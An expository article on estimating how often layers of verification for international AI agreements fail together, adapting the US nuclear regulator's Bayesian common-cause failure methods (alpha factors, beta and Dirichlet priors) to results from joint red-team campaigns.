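# Using joint red-team campaigns to estimate dependence between layers of AI verification

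## What would a joint red-team campaign reveal about layered verification?

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check that the others are keeping it. It matters for agreements on AI because a state that limits its AI development may lose ground to a rival that secretly continues. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other.

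Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with AI agreements, but a determined violator could probably evade any one of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including satellite imaging, energy monitoring and data center inspections, and discusses how a violator might evade them. For instance, a violator could build a data center underground, or inside a power plant that masks its electricity use. The paper proposes combining methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. A *layer* of verification is one method, or group of methods, meant to detect a violation by itself.

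Adding layers of verification helps only if the layers have different weaknesses. If several layers share a weakness, a violator who finds it can evade all of them at once. One proposal for measuring how often this happens borrows from nuclear safety. Red teams, experts who play the violator, would try to evade all the layers together, and analysts would use Bayes' rule to update a starting estimate with the results.

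Most of the layers are still at an early stage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still needed years of research. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still describe mechanisms of varying maturity and call for more research and testing. So there is no history of real violations, caught or missed, that would show how often the layers fail together.

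### Six "largely independent" layers

Baker and colleagues built their report around the idea of layers. They consider AI work on a large scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and a violator with the resources of a major government. In their scheme the party under inspection declares what it does with its AI chips. The verifier then has four things to confirm: that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centers exist. A layer, in their usage, contains one mechanism for each of these four subgoals and can therefore do the whole job. They propose six:

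- security features built into AI chips, which could make a chip keep a signed record of its work
- network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, which measure such things as power draw and so reveal work that nobody declared
- whistleblower programs
- interviews of personnel
- national intelligence activities

The report calls these "six largely independent assurances of compliance" and states that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance without the others. "Independent" here refers to design, because the report lists the plausible mechanisms and sorts them into groups that overlap as little as possible, each resting on its own assumptions.

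Statistical independence is a stricter property. A *miss* is a layer's failure to detect a violation it should have detected. Two layers are statistically independent if a miss by one does not change the probability of a miss by the other, and *dependence* is how much it changes that probability. Two layers can share no parts and still be heavily dependent.

The report itself describes several causes that could weaken more than one layer at once. Training spread over thousands of consumer devices would undermine the chip features, network taps and sensors together, because all three watch specialized AI chips. A violator that confides in only a few well-vetted people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, which rely on a large workforce. (The paper that introduced GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and the one that introduced Gemini lists 1,254.) Automation of AI research could shrink that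 workforce and weaken the same layers. The chip layer also depends on other detection methods. Chips that refuse to run prohibited work would address hidden data centers only after somebody had found the older hardware, probably through non-technical means and satellite images, so Baker and colleagues call this mechanism only partly redundant.

Dependence can also work in the verifier's favor. A state that wants to tamper with chips needs engineers to find a flaw or alter a design, and any of them could become a whistleblower. An attack on the chip layer therefore raises the chance that a personnel layer catches the violation, and the two layers fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Which of these effects is larger has to be determined empirically, because it cannot be inferred from the design of the layers.

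Baker and colleagues note that many of the technologies in the verification layers "have yet to be built or stress-tested". A hardware-security expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component that protects secrets) they had obtained. The report lists red teaming "of developed proposals" among the open problems and suggests that companies or intelligence agencies could do it, or that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could run a contest. The red teaming would come after pilot programs and before mass manufacture. Wasil and colleagues had earlier listed red-team exercises against whole verification regimes as future work.

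Such exercises would show engineers which weaknesses to fix. Estimating dependence also requires counting how often the layers fail together. The unit of this count is a *campaign*, one complete red-team attempt to carry out a prohibited activity without detection by any layer. A campaign that every layer under test misses is a *joint evasion*.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

A violator needs to defeat only one of the four subgoals and will presumably choose the weakest, but to defeat that one it has to get past every layer. The value of several layers therefore depends on the probability that all of them miss the same violation.

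If two layers each miss 10% of violations and are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, so the probability of evading both is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also calculates 1% for mechanisms that a violator can circumvent with probabilities of 20% and 5%, provided the mechanisms are fully independent. The probability falls quickly as layers are added. In a discussion of safety techniques for AI systems, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion.

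Now let some shared cause defeat both layers in 5% of violations, while each layer's overall miss rate stays at 10%. The cause might be a flaw in the computers that analyze the data from both network taps and power sensors. Half of each layer's misses now come from it. In the other 95% of violations each layer must miss at some lower rate q, such that

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10,

which makes q about 0.053. If these remaining misses are independent of each other, the probability of joint evasion is

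0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

The share of violations that both layers miss is 5.3%, more than five times the 1% expected if the layers were independent. When the first layer misses a violation, the second also misses it in 53% of cases instead of 10%. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 violations.

| Outcome | Independent layers | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers miss | 10 | 53 |
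| Only the first misses | 90 | 47 |
| Only the second misses | 90 | 47 |
| Neither misses | 810 | 853 |

Adding layers does not fix this if the shared cause defeats them too. Six independent layers that each miss 10% of violations would all miss only one violation in a million. If the same cause defeats all six in 5% of violations, joint evasion stays at about 5%, however good the layers are otherwise. Even a cause that defeats both layers in just 1% of violations raises joint evasion from 1% to 1.8% for two layers with the same 10% miss rates.

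The layers' individual miss rates set only loose limits on how often both miss the same violation. If two layers each miss 10% of violations, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0%, if their blind spots never overlap, to 10%, if they overlap completely. In Harack and colleagues' example, the upper limit is 5%, the miss rate of the better mechanism.

### Why separate tests cannot show it

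Suppose one laboratory tests the first layer against 1,000 simulated violations and another tests the second layer against 1,000 others. Each layer misses 100 violations in both columns of the table (10 + 90 in one, 53 + 47 in the other), so the laboratories would report the same results in either case. Repeating the tests would make the two 10% estimates more precise, but the rate of joint evasion could still be anywhere between zero and 10%. An engineer who read both reports might notice the same software flaw in each and have good reason to suspect dependence, but could not tell from the reports how often the flaw lets the same violation past both layers.

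A joint campaign tests both layers against the same violation. A red team might try to hide a prohibited training run in a data center that has network taps and power sensors, and the organizers would record whether each layer detected it. The result of each campaign then falls into one of the four rows of the table. The organizers have to keep recording after the first alarm, because if the exercise stops as soon as the taps detect something, they can't learn whether the sensors would have missed it.

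An *event* is a campaign in which at least one layer missed. Events carry most of the information about dependence, as the table shows. With independent layers, 1,000 violations produce 190 events, of which 10, or about one in nineteen, are joint evasions. With the shared cause, they produce 147 events, of which 53, or more than one in three, are joint evasions. Counting joint evasions among events therefore clearly distinguishes two cases that look identical when the layers are tested separately.

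Real exercises will yield much less data, because campaigns against realistic installations need skilled people, hardware and time. A handful of events could easily include no joint evasions, or several, by luck. Analysts therefore need a way to combine a few results with what they already had reason to believe.

### Learning from a few events

Call θ the unknown probability that an event is a joint evasion. Before the campaigns, analysts describe their uncertainty about θ by a probability distribution, the *prior*. Afterwards Bayes' rule gives the revised distribution, the *posterior*. For each possible value of θ,

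posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × probability of the results if θ is true,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Values of θ that made the results likely gain weight, and values that made them unlikely lose it.

If s of n events turn out to be joint evasions, the probability of those results is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s). This assumes that every event has the same chance of being a joint evasion, whatever happened in the others. (A red team that repeats a trick that worked last time breaks the assumption.)

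A convenient prior is the beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape. The height of Beta(a, b) at θ is proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When the two expressions are multiplied the exponents simply add, so the posterior is again a beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s).

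The calculation just adds the number of joint evasions to a and the number of other events to b. The sum a + b is the *prior weight*, the number of observed events that the prior is equivalent to.

Suppose analysts start with a Beta(1, 9) prior, which means they expect about 10% of events to be joint evasions. Red teams then run 50 campaigns. Both layers detect the violation in 40 of them, exactly one layer misses it in seven, and both miss it in three. Only the ten campaigns with a miss count as events, so the posterior is Beta(1 + 3, 9 + 7), or Beta(4, 16), and its mean is 4/20, or 20%. This is halfway between the 10% the analysts expected and the 30% they observed, because the prior carries as much weight as the ten observed events.

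The estimate is still rough, since θ has a 95% probability under this posterior of lying between about 6% and 40%. It also depends heavily on how confident the analysts were in their prior. If they had started with Beta(10, 90), which has the same mean as their prior but ten times the weight, the same ten events would have moved their estimate only from 10% to about 12%.

The 20% is a share of events, so the analysts multiply it by the frequency of events to estimate the probability that a campaign evades both layers. Ten of the 50 campaigns, or 20%, were events, so the estimated probability is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. The 40 campaigns that both layers detected affect only the frequency of events.

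The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already uses Bayesian updating for common-cause failures, in which two or more components fail through one shared cause. It uses equipment failures at operating plants to estimate alpha factors, the fractions of failure events in which a given number of components fail together. Using red-team results instead of operating failures is a proposal, and the NRC's experience does not show that it would work. Pumps and valves fail without being attacked, and the record of their failures grows as long as the plants run. Red-team results depend on which attackers, tools and time limits the organizers choose, and on which attacks the attackers then choose.

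## How does the US nuclear regulator update its estimates of common-cause failure?

Nuclear plants install important equipment in groups, such as two or four identical pumps, so that the plant stays safe when one fails. The NRC tracks the failures that defeat this protection, called common-cause failures, in a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains and analyzes. Analysts convert each failure report into counts and pool the counts from the whole industry to form a prior. They then update the prior with the counts for one kind of equipment failure, such as pumps failing to start.

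### Alpha factors

Take a group of m components, and let nₖ be the number of events in which exactly k of them failed through a shared cause. The alpha factor for k failures is

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

Suppose that groups of three pumps have produced 100 events: 96 in which one pump failed, three in which two failed, and one in which all three failed. Then alpha-1 is 0.96, alpha-2 is 0.03 and alpha-3 is 0.01. By convention, n₁ also includes ordinary independent failures, which make up the great majority of events. In a group of two, alpha-2 is the fraction of events in which both components fail, so it corresponds to θ in a test of two layers. A risk analyst likewise combines alpha-2 with how often the pumps fail to get the probability that both are out of action.

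A group of three has three unknown fractions, which must add up to 1. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to describe them together. It has one positive parameter for each outcome, and its height is proportional to

α₁^(a₁ − 1) × α₂^(a₂ − 1) × … × αₘ^(aₘ − 1).

Analysts update the prior as they would a beta distribution, by adding n₁ to a₁, n₂ to a₂ and so on. The sum of the parameters, A, is the weight of the prior, and the mean of αₖ is aₖ/A. Each αₖ on its own has a Beta(aₖ, A − aₖ) distribution. For example, a Dirichlet(9, 0.8, 0.2) prior has a weight of 10 and a mean of 2% for α₃. After ten events (eight single failures, one double and one triple), it becomes Dirichlet(17, 1.8, 1.2), and the mean of α₃ rises to 6%.

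In practice, the laboratory models each alpha factor with a separate beta distribution, ignoring that when one factor is higher, the others must be lower. Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023), in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, tested this simplification on groups of eight pumps and found that it changed the variance of a sum of alpha factors by less than 1%. The effect is small because alpha-1 is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. They advise that the full Dirichlet distribution may be better when the outcomes are not rare, and this could well be true of joint evasions in a red-team exercise.

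### From failure reports to counts

The data come from the plants' equipment failure records and the event reports that plants file with the NRC. Two analysts review and code each candidate event. A risk analyst then checks the results for consistency, and experts from outside the laboratory, usually from industry bodies, do a final review.

Many of the reports are ambiguous. One pump may have failed outright while its twin was only worn, or two pumps may have failed weeks apart for reasons that look similar. The analysts make three judgments about such an event:

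- component degradation: how close each component came to complete failure
- timing: how close together the failures occurred
- shared cause: how likely it is that the same cause lay behind them

They express each judgment as a number, with 1.0 for a clear case. Together, these numbers determine the impact vector, which has one entry for each possible number of failed components. When two of four components have clearly failed together, the vector is (0, 1, 0, 0), where the 1 in the second position represents one double failure.

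Analysts record ambiguous events as fractional counts. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists a 1998 event in a group of two components with the vector (1.8, 0.1), where the first number counts single failures and the second counts double failures. This fits two outright failures to which the analysts gave a one-in-ten chance of being a common-cause event. Nine-tenths of two single failures gives 1.8, and one-tenth of a double failure gives 0.1. Another event from the same year has the vector (1.45, 0.025), which fits one component that failed, one that half failed, and a one-in-twenty chance of a common cause.

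This method keeps doubtful events in the data without counting them in full, but the fractions are still opinions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that coding an event takes engineering judgment and that analysts could interpret the same report differently. The update does not account for this uncertainty. It counts an entry of 0.1 as exactly one-tenth of an observed double failure, so the posterior is somewhat narrower than it should be.

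### Building the generic prior

Common-cause failures are so rare that a single type of equipment may have only one or two on record. The laboratory therefore pools events from all types of equipment into a generic prior. For the 2021 version, Ma and colleagues used 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures from 1997 to 2015. The component groups ranged in size from two to 16, and each size needs its own set of alpha factors.

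The analysts use all the data for every group size by estimating what each event would have looked like in a larger or smaller group. This mapping only requires counting combinations when the new group is smaller. If two of four components failed, a random pair from the four has a 1/6 chance of containing both failed components and a 4/6 chance of containing exactly one, so the event adds 0.17 double failures and 0.67 single failures to the counts for groups of two.

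Nobody knows whether a cause that disabled two components would have disabled a third, so mapping data up from smaller groups to larger ones requires an assumption. The laboratory's model assumes that each additional component would have failed with the same probability, ρ. A double failure in a group of two then counts as ρ triple failures in a group of three and ρ² fourfold failures in a group of four. Lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the fourfold count from 0.64 to 0.04. The laboratory used values of up to 0.85 until 2003, when it judged them very conservative and recommended a maximum of 0.5.

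Counts of independent failures only need to be scaled by group size, because a group with twice as many components has twice as many chances of an independent failure. The records do not give the group sizes for the 7,493 independent failures, so the analysts use the average group size for common-cause events, 5.23, as an estimate. The scaled count for a group of two is 7,493 × 2/5.23, or about 2,865.

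In 56 of the 268 events, a clear shared cause made every component in the group fail at once. The analysts treat these complete failures separately, probably because mapping them between group sizes would create too many. Groups of three, for example, had 12 complete failures. Mapping would have added another 27, made up of 10 from larger groups and half of the 34 from groups of two.

Instead, the analysts fit a curve to the share of common-cause events that were complete failures at each group size m:

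ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b(1 − e^(−m)).

On the fitted curve, P falls from 51% in groups of two to 30% in groups of three and 17% in groups of four, then levels off at about 7%. The fit is rough, implying 10.8 complete failures in groups of four when the database contains two. One possible reason is that group sizes with no complete failures are left out of the fit. When Zhang and colleagues did this with pump data, they had only two points left to fit. Groups of four pumps had no complete failures in 14 common-cause events, but the curve implied 1.6.

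A few complete failures come from what the NRC calls lethal shocks, causes that would disable every component in a group of any size. Zhang and colleagues tried counting these separately and carrying each one over in full to every group size. The estimates for groups of two did not change, and those for groups of three or four rose by 20% to 40%. For larger groups the increase reached several orders of magnitude, although the pump data contained only one lethal shock. They consider this approach "technically more defensible" and suggest it for future versions. For a system of six verification layers, the decision to count lethal shocks separately could affect the estimate more than any other part of the procedure.

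For groups of two, the mapped and fitted counts come to 62.3 double failures in 3,042 events, which gives alpha-2 a mean of 0.0205. A prior with the weight of 3,042 events would overwhelm the data for any one type of equipment, so the laboratory uses a diffuse distribution that keeps the mean but discards most of the weight.

It does this with a constrained noninformative prior. An ordinary noninformative prior affects the result as little as possible. The usual choice for one unknown fraction is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is equivalent to half a failure in one trial. Half a failure is a lot when the data contain none, so for rare events this prior biases the estimate upward. The constrained version still has about half a failure but spreads it over enough trials to give the right mean, μ. In its simplified form the parameters are

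a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 × (1 − μ)/μ,

which for μ = 0.0205 gives Beta(0.5, 23.9). The laboratory's software produces a similar result, Beta(0.469, 22.41), with a mean of 0.0205 and a weight of about 23. The standard deviation is 0.029, larger than the mean. With the full weight of the data it would have been 0.0026.

Under this formula the prior weight is about 0.5/μ, so it depends on how rare the failure is, not on how much data the analysts had. Larger groups seldom fail completely, so their priors have much more weight.

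| Components in group | Mean fraction of events in which all fail | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0205 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 59 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 93 |
| 6 | 0.00048 | 229 |
| 8 | 0.00024 | 396 |

The weights for larger groups also depend on how the software combines the separate alpha factors into one Dirichlet distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that, for groups of eight pumps, the software had in effect multiplied every count by 0.18, which reduced 4,813 events to a weight of 875. They call the basis for this adjustment "unknown". The laboratory plans to replace it with a method that searches for the Dirichlet distribution whose means and variances are closest to those of the separate constrained priors. For the same pumps, the new method gives a weight of 74 with nearly the same means.

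The means have also changed between versions. In the NRC's 1998 guidelines, the mean of alpha-2 for groups of two was 0.047, and in later versions it was between 0.0175 and 0.041. The mean for six components all failing together fell from 0.0123 in 1998 to 0.00048 in 2021, a factor of about 26. The data cover different years, but the lower value of ρ probably explains part of the drop. Mapping a double failure up to a group of six multiplies it by ρ⁴, which is 0.52 for ρ = 0.85 and 0.06 for ρ = 0.5.

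### Updating the estimate for pumps

Ma and colleagues work through an update for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. The prior in this example is an older one from 2005, Beta(0.4345, 10.246) for alpha-2 in groups of two. It has a mean of 0.041 and a weight of about 11. After mapping, the data consist of

- 442.91 independent failures
- 12.26 single failures from common-cause events
- 7.25 double failures

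for a total of 462.4 events. The raw fraction of double failures is 7.25/462.4, or 0.0157. The update adds 7.25 to the first parameter and the other 455.17 events to the second:

Beta(0.4345 + 7.25, 10.246 + 455.17) = Beta(7.69, 465.42).

The posterior mean is 7.69/473.1, or 0.0162. This is very close to the raw fraction because the data have 98% of the combined weight. The choice of prior therefore hardly matters. The 2021 prior has half the mean of the 2005 one, but would have given a posterior mean of 0.0159.

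With little data the prior would dominate. Suppose analysts used the 2021 generic prior for a red-team exercise with two layers that produced ten events. (Whether a prior from pumps and valves is suitable for verification layers is a separate question.) The prior would carry 70% of the combined weight. If three of the ten events were joint evasions, the posterior mean would be

(0.469 + 3)/(22.88 + 10) = 0.106,

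about a third of the 30% that the exercise observed. That is still five times the prior mean, so a few joint evasions would be far from useless. If there were no joint evasions, the estimate would fall only from 0.0205 to 0.0143.

For six layers, the prior has a weight of 229, so ten events make up only 4% of the total weight. Even if all six layers missed in three of the ten events, the posterior mean for a complete failure would be 1.3%.

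### Separate priors for each type of component

While preparing the 2021 prior, the laboratory's analysts noticed that pumps, valves and generators fail together at different rates, whereas pooling all equipment assumes the rates are about equal. Zhang and colleagues then built priors for five types of component, using the same method and years of data, though additions or changes to the database raised the number of events by one. The table compares the priors for groups of two components.

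| Component type | Common-cause events, 1997–2015 | Prior mean of alpha-2 | Compared with generic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (all types) | 268 | 0.0205 | |
| Pumps | 47 | 0.0112 | 45% lower |
| Valves | 123 | 0.0354 | 73% higher |
| Strainers | 51 | 0.0968 | 4.7 times as high |
| Generators | 15 | 0.0079 | 61% lower |
| Other | 33 | 0.0093 | 54% lower |

The highest mean is twelve times the lowest. Strainers filter a plant's intake water, and debris can plug several at once, which would explain why they fail together so often.

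The new priors change the final estimates less when there is more data. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the data from 2006 to 2020 contain 1.35 double failures in about 146 events. Replacing the generic prior with the pump prior, whose mean is 45% lower, reduces the posterior mean by only 10%, from 0.0108 to 0.0097. Auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply a plant's steam generators with water when the main supply fails, have only about 17 events, including one double failure. The same change of prior reduces their estimate by 33%, from 0.0365 to 0.0246. For one kind of safety valve with almost no recorded failures, the posterior changes nearly as much as the prior.

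Seventeen events is closer to what a series of red-team campaigns might produce. With that many events, the NRC's analysts get estimates that differ by a third depending on which of two defensible priors they use.

Separate priors also have a drawback, since each is based on fewer events. Fewer events do not necessarily make a prior more diffuse, because the method sets the weight mainly by the mean. The generator prior comes from only 15 common-cause events but has a weight of about 62, while the generic prior comes from 268 and has a weight of 23. The strainer prior comes from 51 events and has a weight of less than 4.

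Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommended component-specific priors over the generic one in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, presented at the PSAM conference on nuclear and other risk assessment in July 2026. The NRC and the laboratory update their estimates every five years. The last update used data from 2006 to 2020. The next, planned for 2026, is to use data from 2011 to 2025 and the component-specific priors.

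The paper also compares priors for different causes of failure. Priors for environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperature, have means two to three times those of the generic priors, while the means for faults inside a component are about 50% lower than the generic ones. Ma and colleagues prefer the component-specific priors, although cause-specific priors in principle suit an investigation in which the cause is already known. They give two reasons: the cause-specific priors mix data from dissimilar equipment, and the database's categories often do not match the deficiencies that NRC investigators are examining.

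They count it as a common-cause failure when redundant copies of the same digital control software all fail for the same reason. But if one digital system controls several pumps and its failure stops them all, they say analysts should put that connection directly into their model of the plant. A model of verification layers would likewise include any known shared part, such as a computer that analyzes data from two layers. The estimate of dependence would then cover only the shared causes that nobody had identified in advance.

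### Fewer failures to learn from

Common-cause failures at US nuclear plants have become much rarer. Ma and colleagues give the following counts, which include failures in which an instrument's setpoint is wrong and failures in groups of more than 16 components. The generic prior left out both.

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
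| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the annual rate still fell by 90%. Having fewer events is presumably good for safety, but it makes the estimates harder to update. The laboratory uses a moving window of 15 years, so the earlier years, which had more events, drop out. In the next window, the nine years from 2012 to 2020 contributed only 57 events across all types of equipment.

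The effect is already visible in the estimates for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. The worked example used 462 events, but the data for 2006 to 2020 contain 146, and the generic prior's share of the combined weight has risen from 5% to 14%. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become "more and more difficult" and suggest that the NRC may need a new method.

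## How are red-team results turned into evidence about dependence?

A joint campaign against two layers, A and B, has one of four outcomes, depending on which layers miss the violation. In *clear-box recording*, the organizers note which of the four occurred. In *black-box recording*, they note only whether the red team evaded the whole system, so the three outcomes in which at least one layer detected the violation are lumped together.

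Let pA be the probability that A misses a violation, whether or not B also misses it, and let pB be the corresponding probability for B. Let pAB be the probability that both miss it. Since pA includes the cases in which both miss, the probability that only A misses is pA − pAB.

| Outcome | Number of campaigns | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | r₁ | pAB |
| Only A misses | r₂ | pA − pAB |
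| Only B misses | r₃ | pB − pAB |
| Neither misses | r₄ | 1 − pA − pB + pAB |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, used this model for a safety system with two differently written programs, either of which can shut down a dangerous plant. (Their manuscript has the two single-failure probabilities the wrong way round.) The probability of a given set of results in n campaigns is multinomial:

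n!/(r₁! r₂! r₃! r₄!) × pAB^r₁ × (pA − pAB)^r₂ × (pB − pAB)^r₃ × (1 − pA − pB + pAB)^r₄.

The factorials count the possible orders of the results. They do not depend on the unknown probabilities, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule. The remaining terms contain three unknowns, and analysts need a joint prior for all of them. For example, they have to decide how much a high value of pA should raise their estimate of pAB.

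### What clear-box recording adds

Littlewood and colleagues examined whether the extra detail improves the estimate of pAB. In their main example, program A is known to fail on one demand in 1,000 and program B on one in 2,000, so they can fail together on at most five demands in 10,000. Their prior makes every joint failure rate from zero to that maximum equally likely. They then calculated how analysts should estimate pAB after 10,000 test demands on which A failed ten times and B five times. The table gives these estimates as joint failures per 10,000 demands.

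| Joint failures in the test | Median, black-box | Median, clear-box | 95th percentile, black-box | 95th percentile, clear-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

When the programs never failed together, clear-box recording lowered the 95th percentile by more than a third. The reduction was only 12% with a prior concentrated around the middle of the range. When all five of B's failures coincided with failures of A, the black-box estimate was too optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues describe the advantages of clear-box recording as small in this example.

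They mistakenly take the absence of joint failures in the first row as a sign of negative correlation, reasoning that independent programs would have produced 2.5. With ten failures of A and five of B in 10,000 demands, independence predicts 10 × 5/10,000, or 0.005. The figure of 2.5 comes from their prior, under which half of B's failures are expected to be joint. Clear-box recording helped by showing that this prior was too pessimistic, since none of B's five failures was shared with A. A record of only "no system failures" would not have shown this.

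A Dirichlet prior for the four outcomes makes updating simple addition, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that the estimate of pAB is then the same whether testers record each layer's result or only whether both layers missed. For instance, a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior and three joint evasions in 20 campaigns give a Beta(4, 20) posterior for pAB, with a mean of 17%, whether the other 17 campaigns included seven single misses or none.

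The other shortcut is to treat pA and pB as known, perhaps from long separate tests of each layer. This gives misleading results if the joint campaigns produce no misses. Suppose each layer is known to miss 10% of violations. The probability that neither misses is 80% if their misses never overlap, but 90% if they overlap completely. Twenty campaigns without a miss are about ten times as likely under complete overlap, so analysts would conclude that the layers are heavily dependent. In the software example, 10,000 demands without any failure raised the median estimate from 2.5 to 4.2 joint failures per 10,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this shortcut only for tests long enough to produce some failures.

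They expect these difficulties will often make clear-box inference unattractive. That makes sense for an engineer who only wants to know pAB. But estimating dependence also requires pA and pB, and black-box records contain no information about either.

### Why raw counts do not fit the alpha-factor model

The NRC's update needs only the numbers of single and double failures, but putting red-team counts straight into it is a problem. Alpha-2 covers only double failures that Ma and colleagues describe as "due to the same cause", and two layers can also miss the same violation for unrelated reasons.

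At nuclear plants such coincidences hardly matter, because components rarely fail. If two independent components each fail with probability q, both fail with probability q², and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)². The share of events that are double failures by pure coincidence is therefore

q²/(1 − (1 − q)²) = q/(2 − q).

| Failure or miss rate of each | Share of events that are coincidental doubles |
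|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 33.3% |

If two pumps each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, both fail in about one of every 2,000 events where at least one fails. The NRC's generic prior for this share in groups of two has a mean of 2.05%, about 40 times as much, so nearly every double failure in the nuclear record is likely to have a shared cause. Two independent verification layers that each miss 30% of attacks would both miss 17.6% (0.09/0.51) of the attacks that get past at least one. Coincidence alone pushes the share above the NRC's mean once each layer misses more than about 4% of attacks.

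Consider 20 campaigns with these results:

- neither layer missed in 10
- only A missed in four
- only B missed in three
- both missed in three

Ten of the 20 campaigns were events, meaning that at least one layer missed, and three of those were joint evasions. These counts are weak evidence of dependence, even though they earlier raised the mean of the two-component prior from Ma and colleagues about fivefold, from 2% to 11%. A missed seven times in all and B six times, so independent layers would be expected to produce 20 × 7/20 × 6/20, or 2.1, joint evasions, only 0.9 fewer than the red teams achieved. If A's seven misses and B's six fell at random among the 20 campaigns, three or more would coincide about one time in three.

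The alpha-factor model also leaves out the campaigns in which neither layer missed. Suppose there had been 190 such campaigns instead of 10, with the same ten events. The miss rates would then be 3.5% for A and 3% for B, and if the layers were independent, we would expect only 0.2 joint evasions in 200 campaigns. The three observed would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The alpha-factor update is the same in both cases because it uses only the ten events.

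### Separating shared causes from coincidences

A simple model separates the two. Let c be the probability that some shared cause defeats both layers in a campaign. In the remaining campaigns, A misses with probability qA and B with probability qB, independently of each other. Then

- pA = c + (1 − c)qA
- pB = c + (1 − c)qB
- pAB = c + (1 − c)qA qB.

If c is zero, the layers are independent. Solving the three equations for c gives

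c = (pAB − pA pB)/(1 − pA − pB + pAB).

The numerator is the excess of joint evasions over what independence predicts, and the denominator is the probability that neither layer misses.

There is an easier way to apply this to counts. The campaigns in which only B missed or neither did cannot have involved the shared cause. In the example there are three of the first and 10 of the second, so when A worked, there were three misses by B for every 10 detections. If no shared cause is present, the ratio should be the same when A misses. A missed alone four times, so there should be about 4 × 3/10, or 1.2, coincidental joint evasions to go with them. In general,

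expected coincidences = (only A × only B)/neither.

An estimated 1.2 of the three joint evasions are coincidences and 1.8 have a shared cause, so the estimate of c is 1.8/20, or 9%. The expected number of coincidences is lower than the 2.1 calculated earlier because a shared cause now explains some of each layer's misses, which leaves fewer to coincide by chance. The estimates of qA and qB are 29% and 23%.

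This estimate is very uncertain. The observed results are only 1.5 times as likely with these values as under the best-fitting model with no shared cause. With uniform priors on c, qA and qB, the posterior for c has a mean of 13% and a 95% range from about 1% to 32%. The posterior probability is 14% that none of the three joint evasions had a shared cause, 22% that one did, 32% that two did, and 32% that all three did. With a Beta(1, 9) prior for c, which has a mean of 10%, the posterior mean falls to 8%, and the probability that none had a shared cause rises to 25%.

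These red teams evaded both layers in three of the 20 campaigns, which gives a direct estimate of 15% for their rate of joint evasion. A verifier that wanted only this rate would not need to know c, but c matters when somebody proposes to change the system. If c is 9% and engineers halve both qA and qB, the probability of joint evasion falls from 15% to 10.5%, because the shared cause remains. If there is no shared cause and the true miss rates are 35% and 30%, halving them cuts the probability from 10.5% to 2.6%. The results of the 20 campaigns are compatible with both cases, so they don't show whether the verifier should improve the existing layers or look for a weakness they have in common.

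c can be positive even when the layers share no flaw. Littlewood and colleagues explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder for both to handle. Differences in skill between red teams can have a similar effect. Suppose half of the teams are skilled and get past each layer 50% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time, and the two layers' misses are independent for any given team. Each layer then misses 30% of attacks overall, and both miss 13% instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent overall. The formula gives a c of 7.5%, although the layers share nothing. This dependence is still real for a verifier that faces a skilled state, but removing a common component would not reduce it.

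The model also doesn't allow for cases where evading one layer makes evading another harder. If tampering with chips makes a whistleblower more likely to come forward, pAB can be lower than pA × pB, and the formula gives a negative c. Analysts who require c to be non-negative would then overestimate the probability of joint evasion, so it is better to estimate pAB directly.

### Finding out why both layers missed

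Analysts can learn more from the same campaigns by reconstructing how each joint evasion got past each layer and judging whether both misses had the same cause. They have an advantage over engineers who study a failed pump, because the red team knows what it did.

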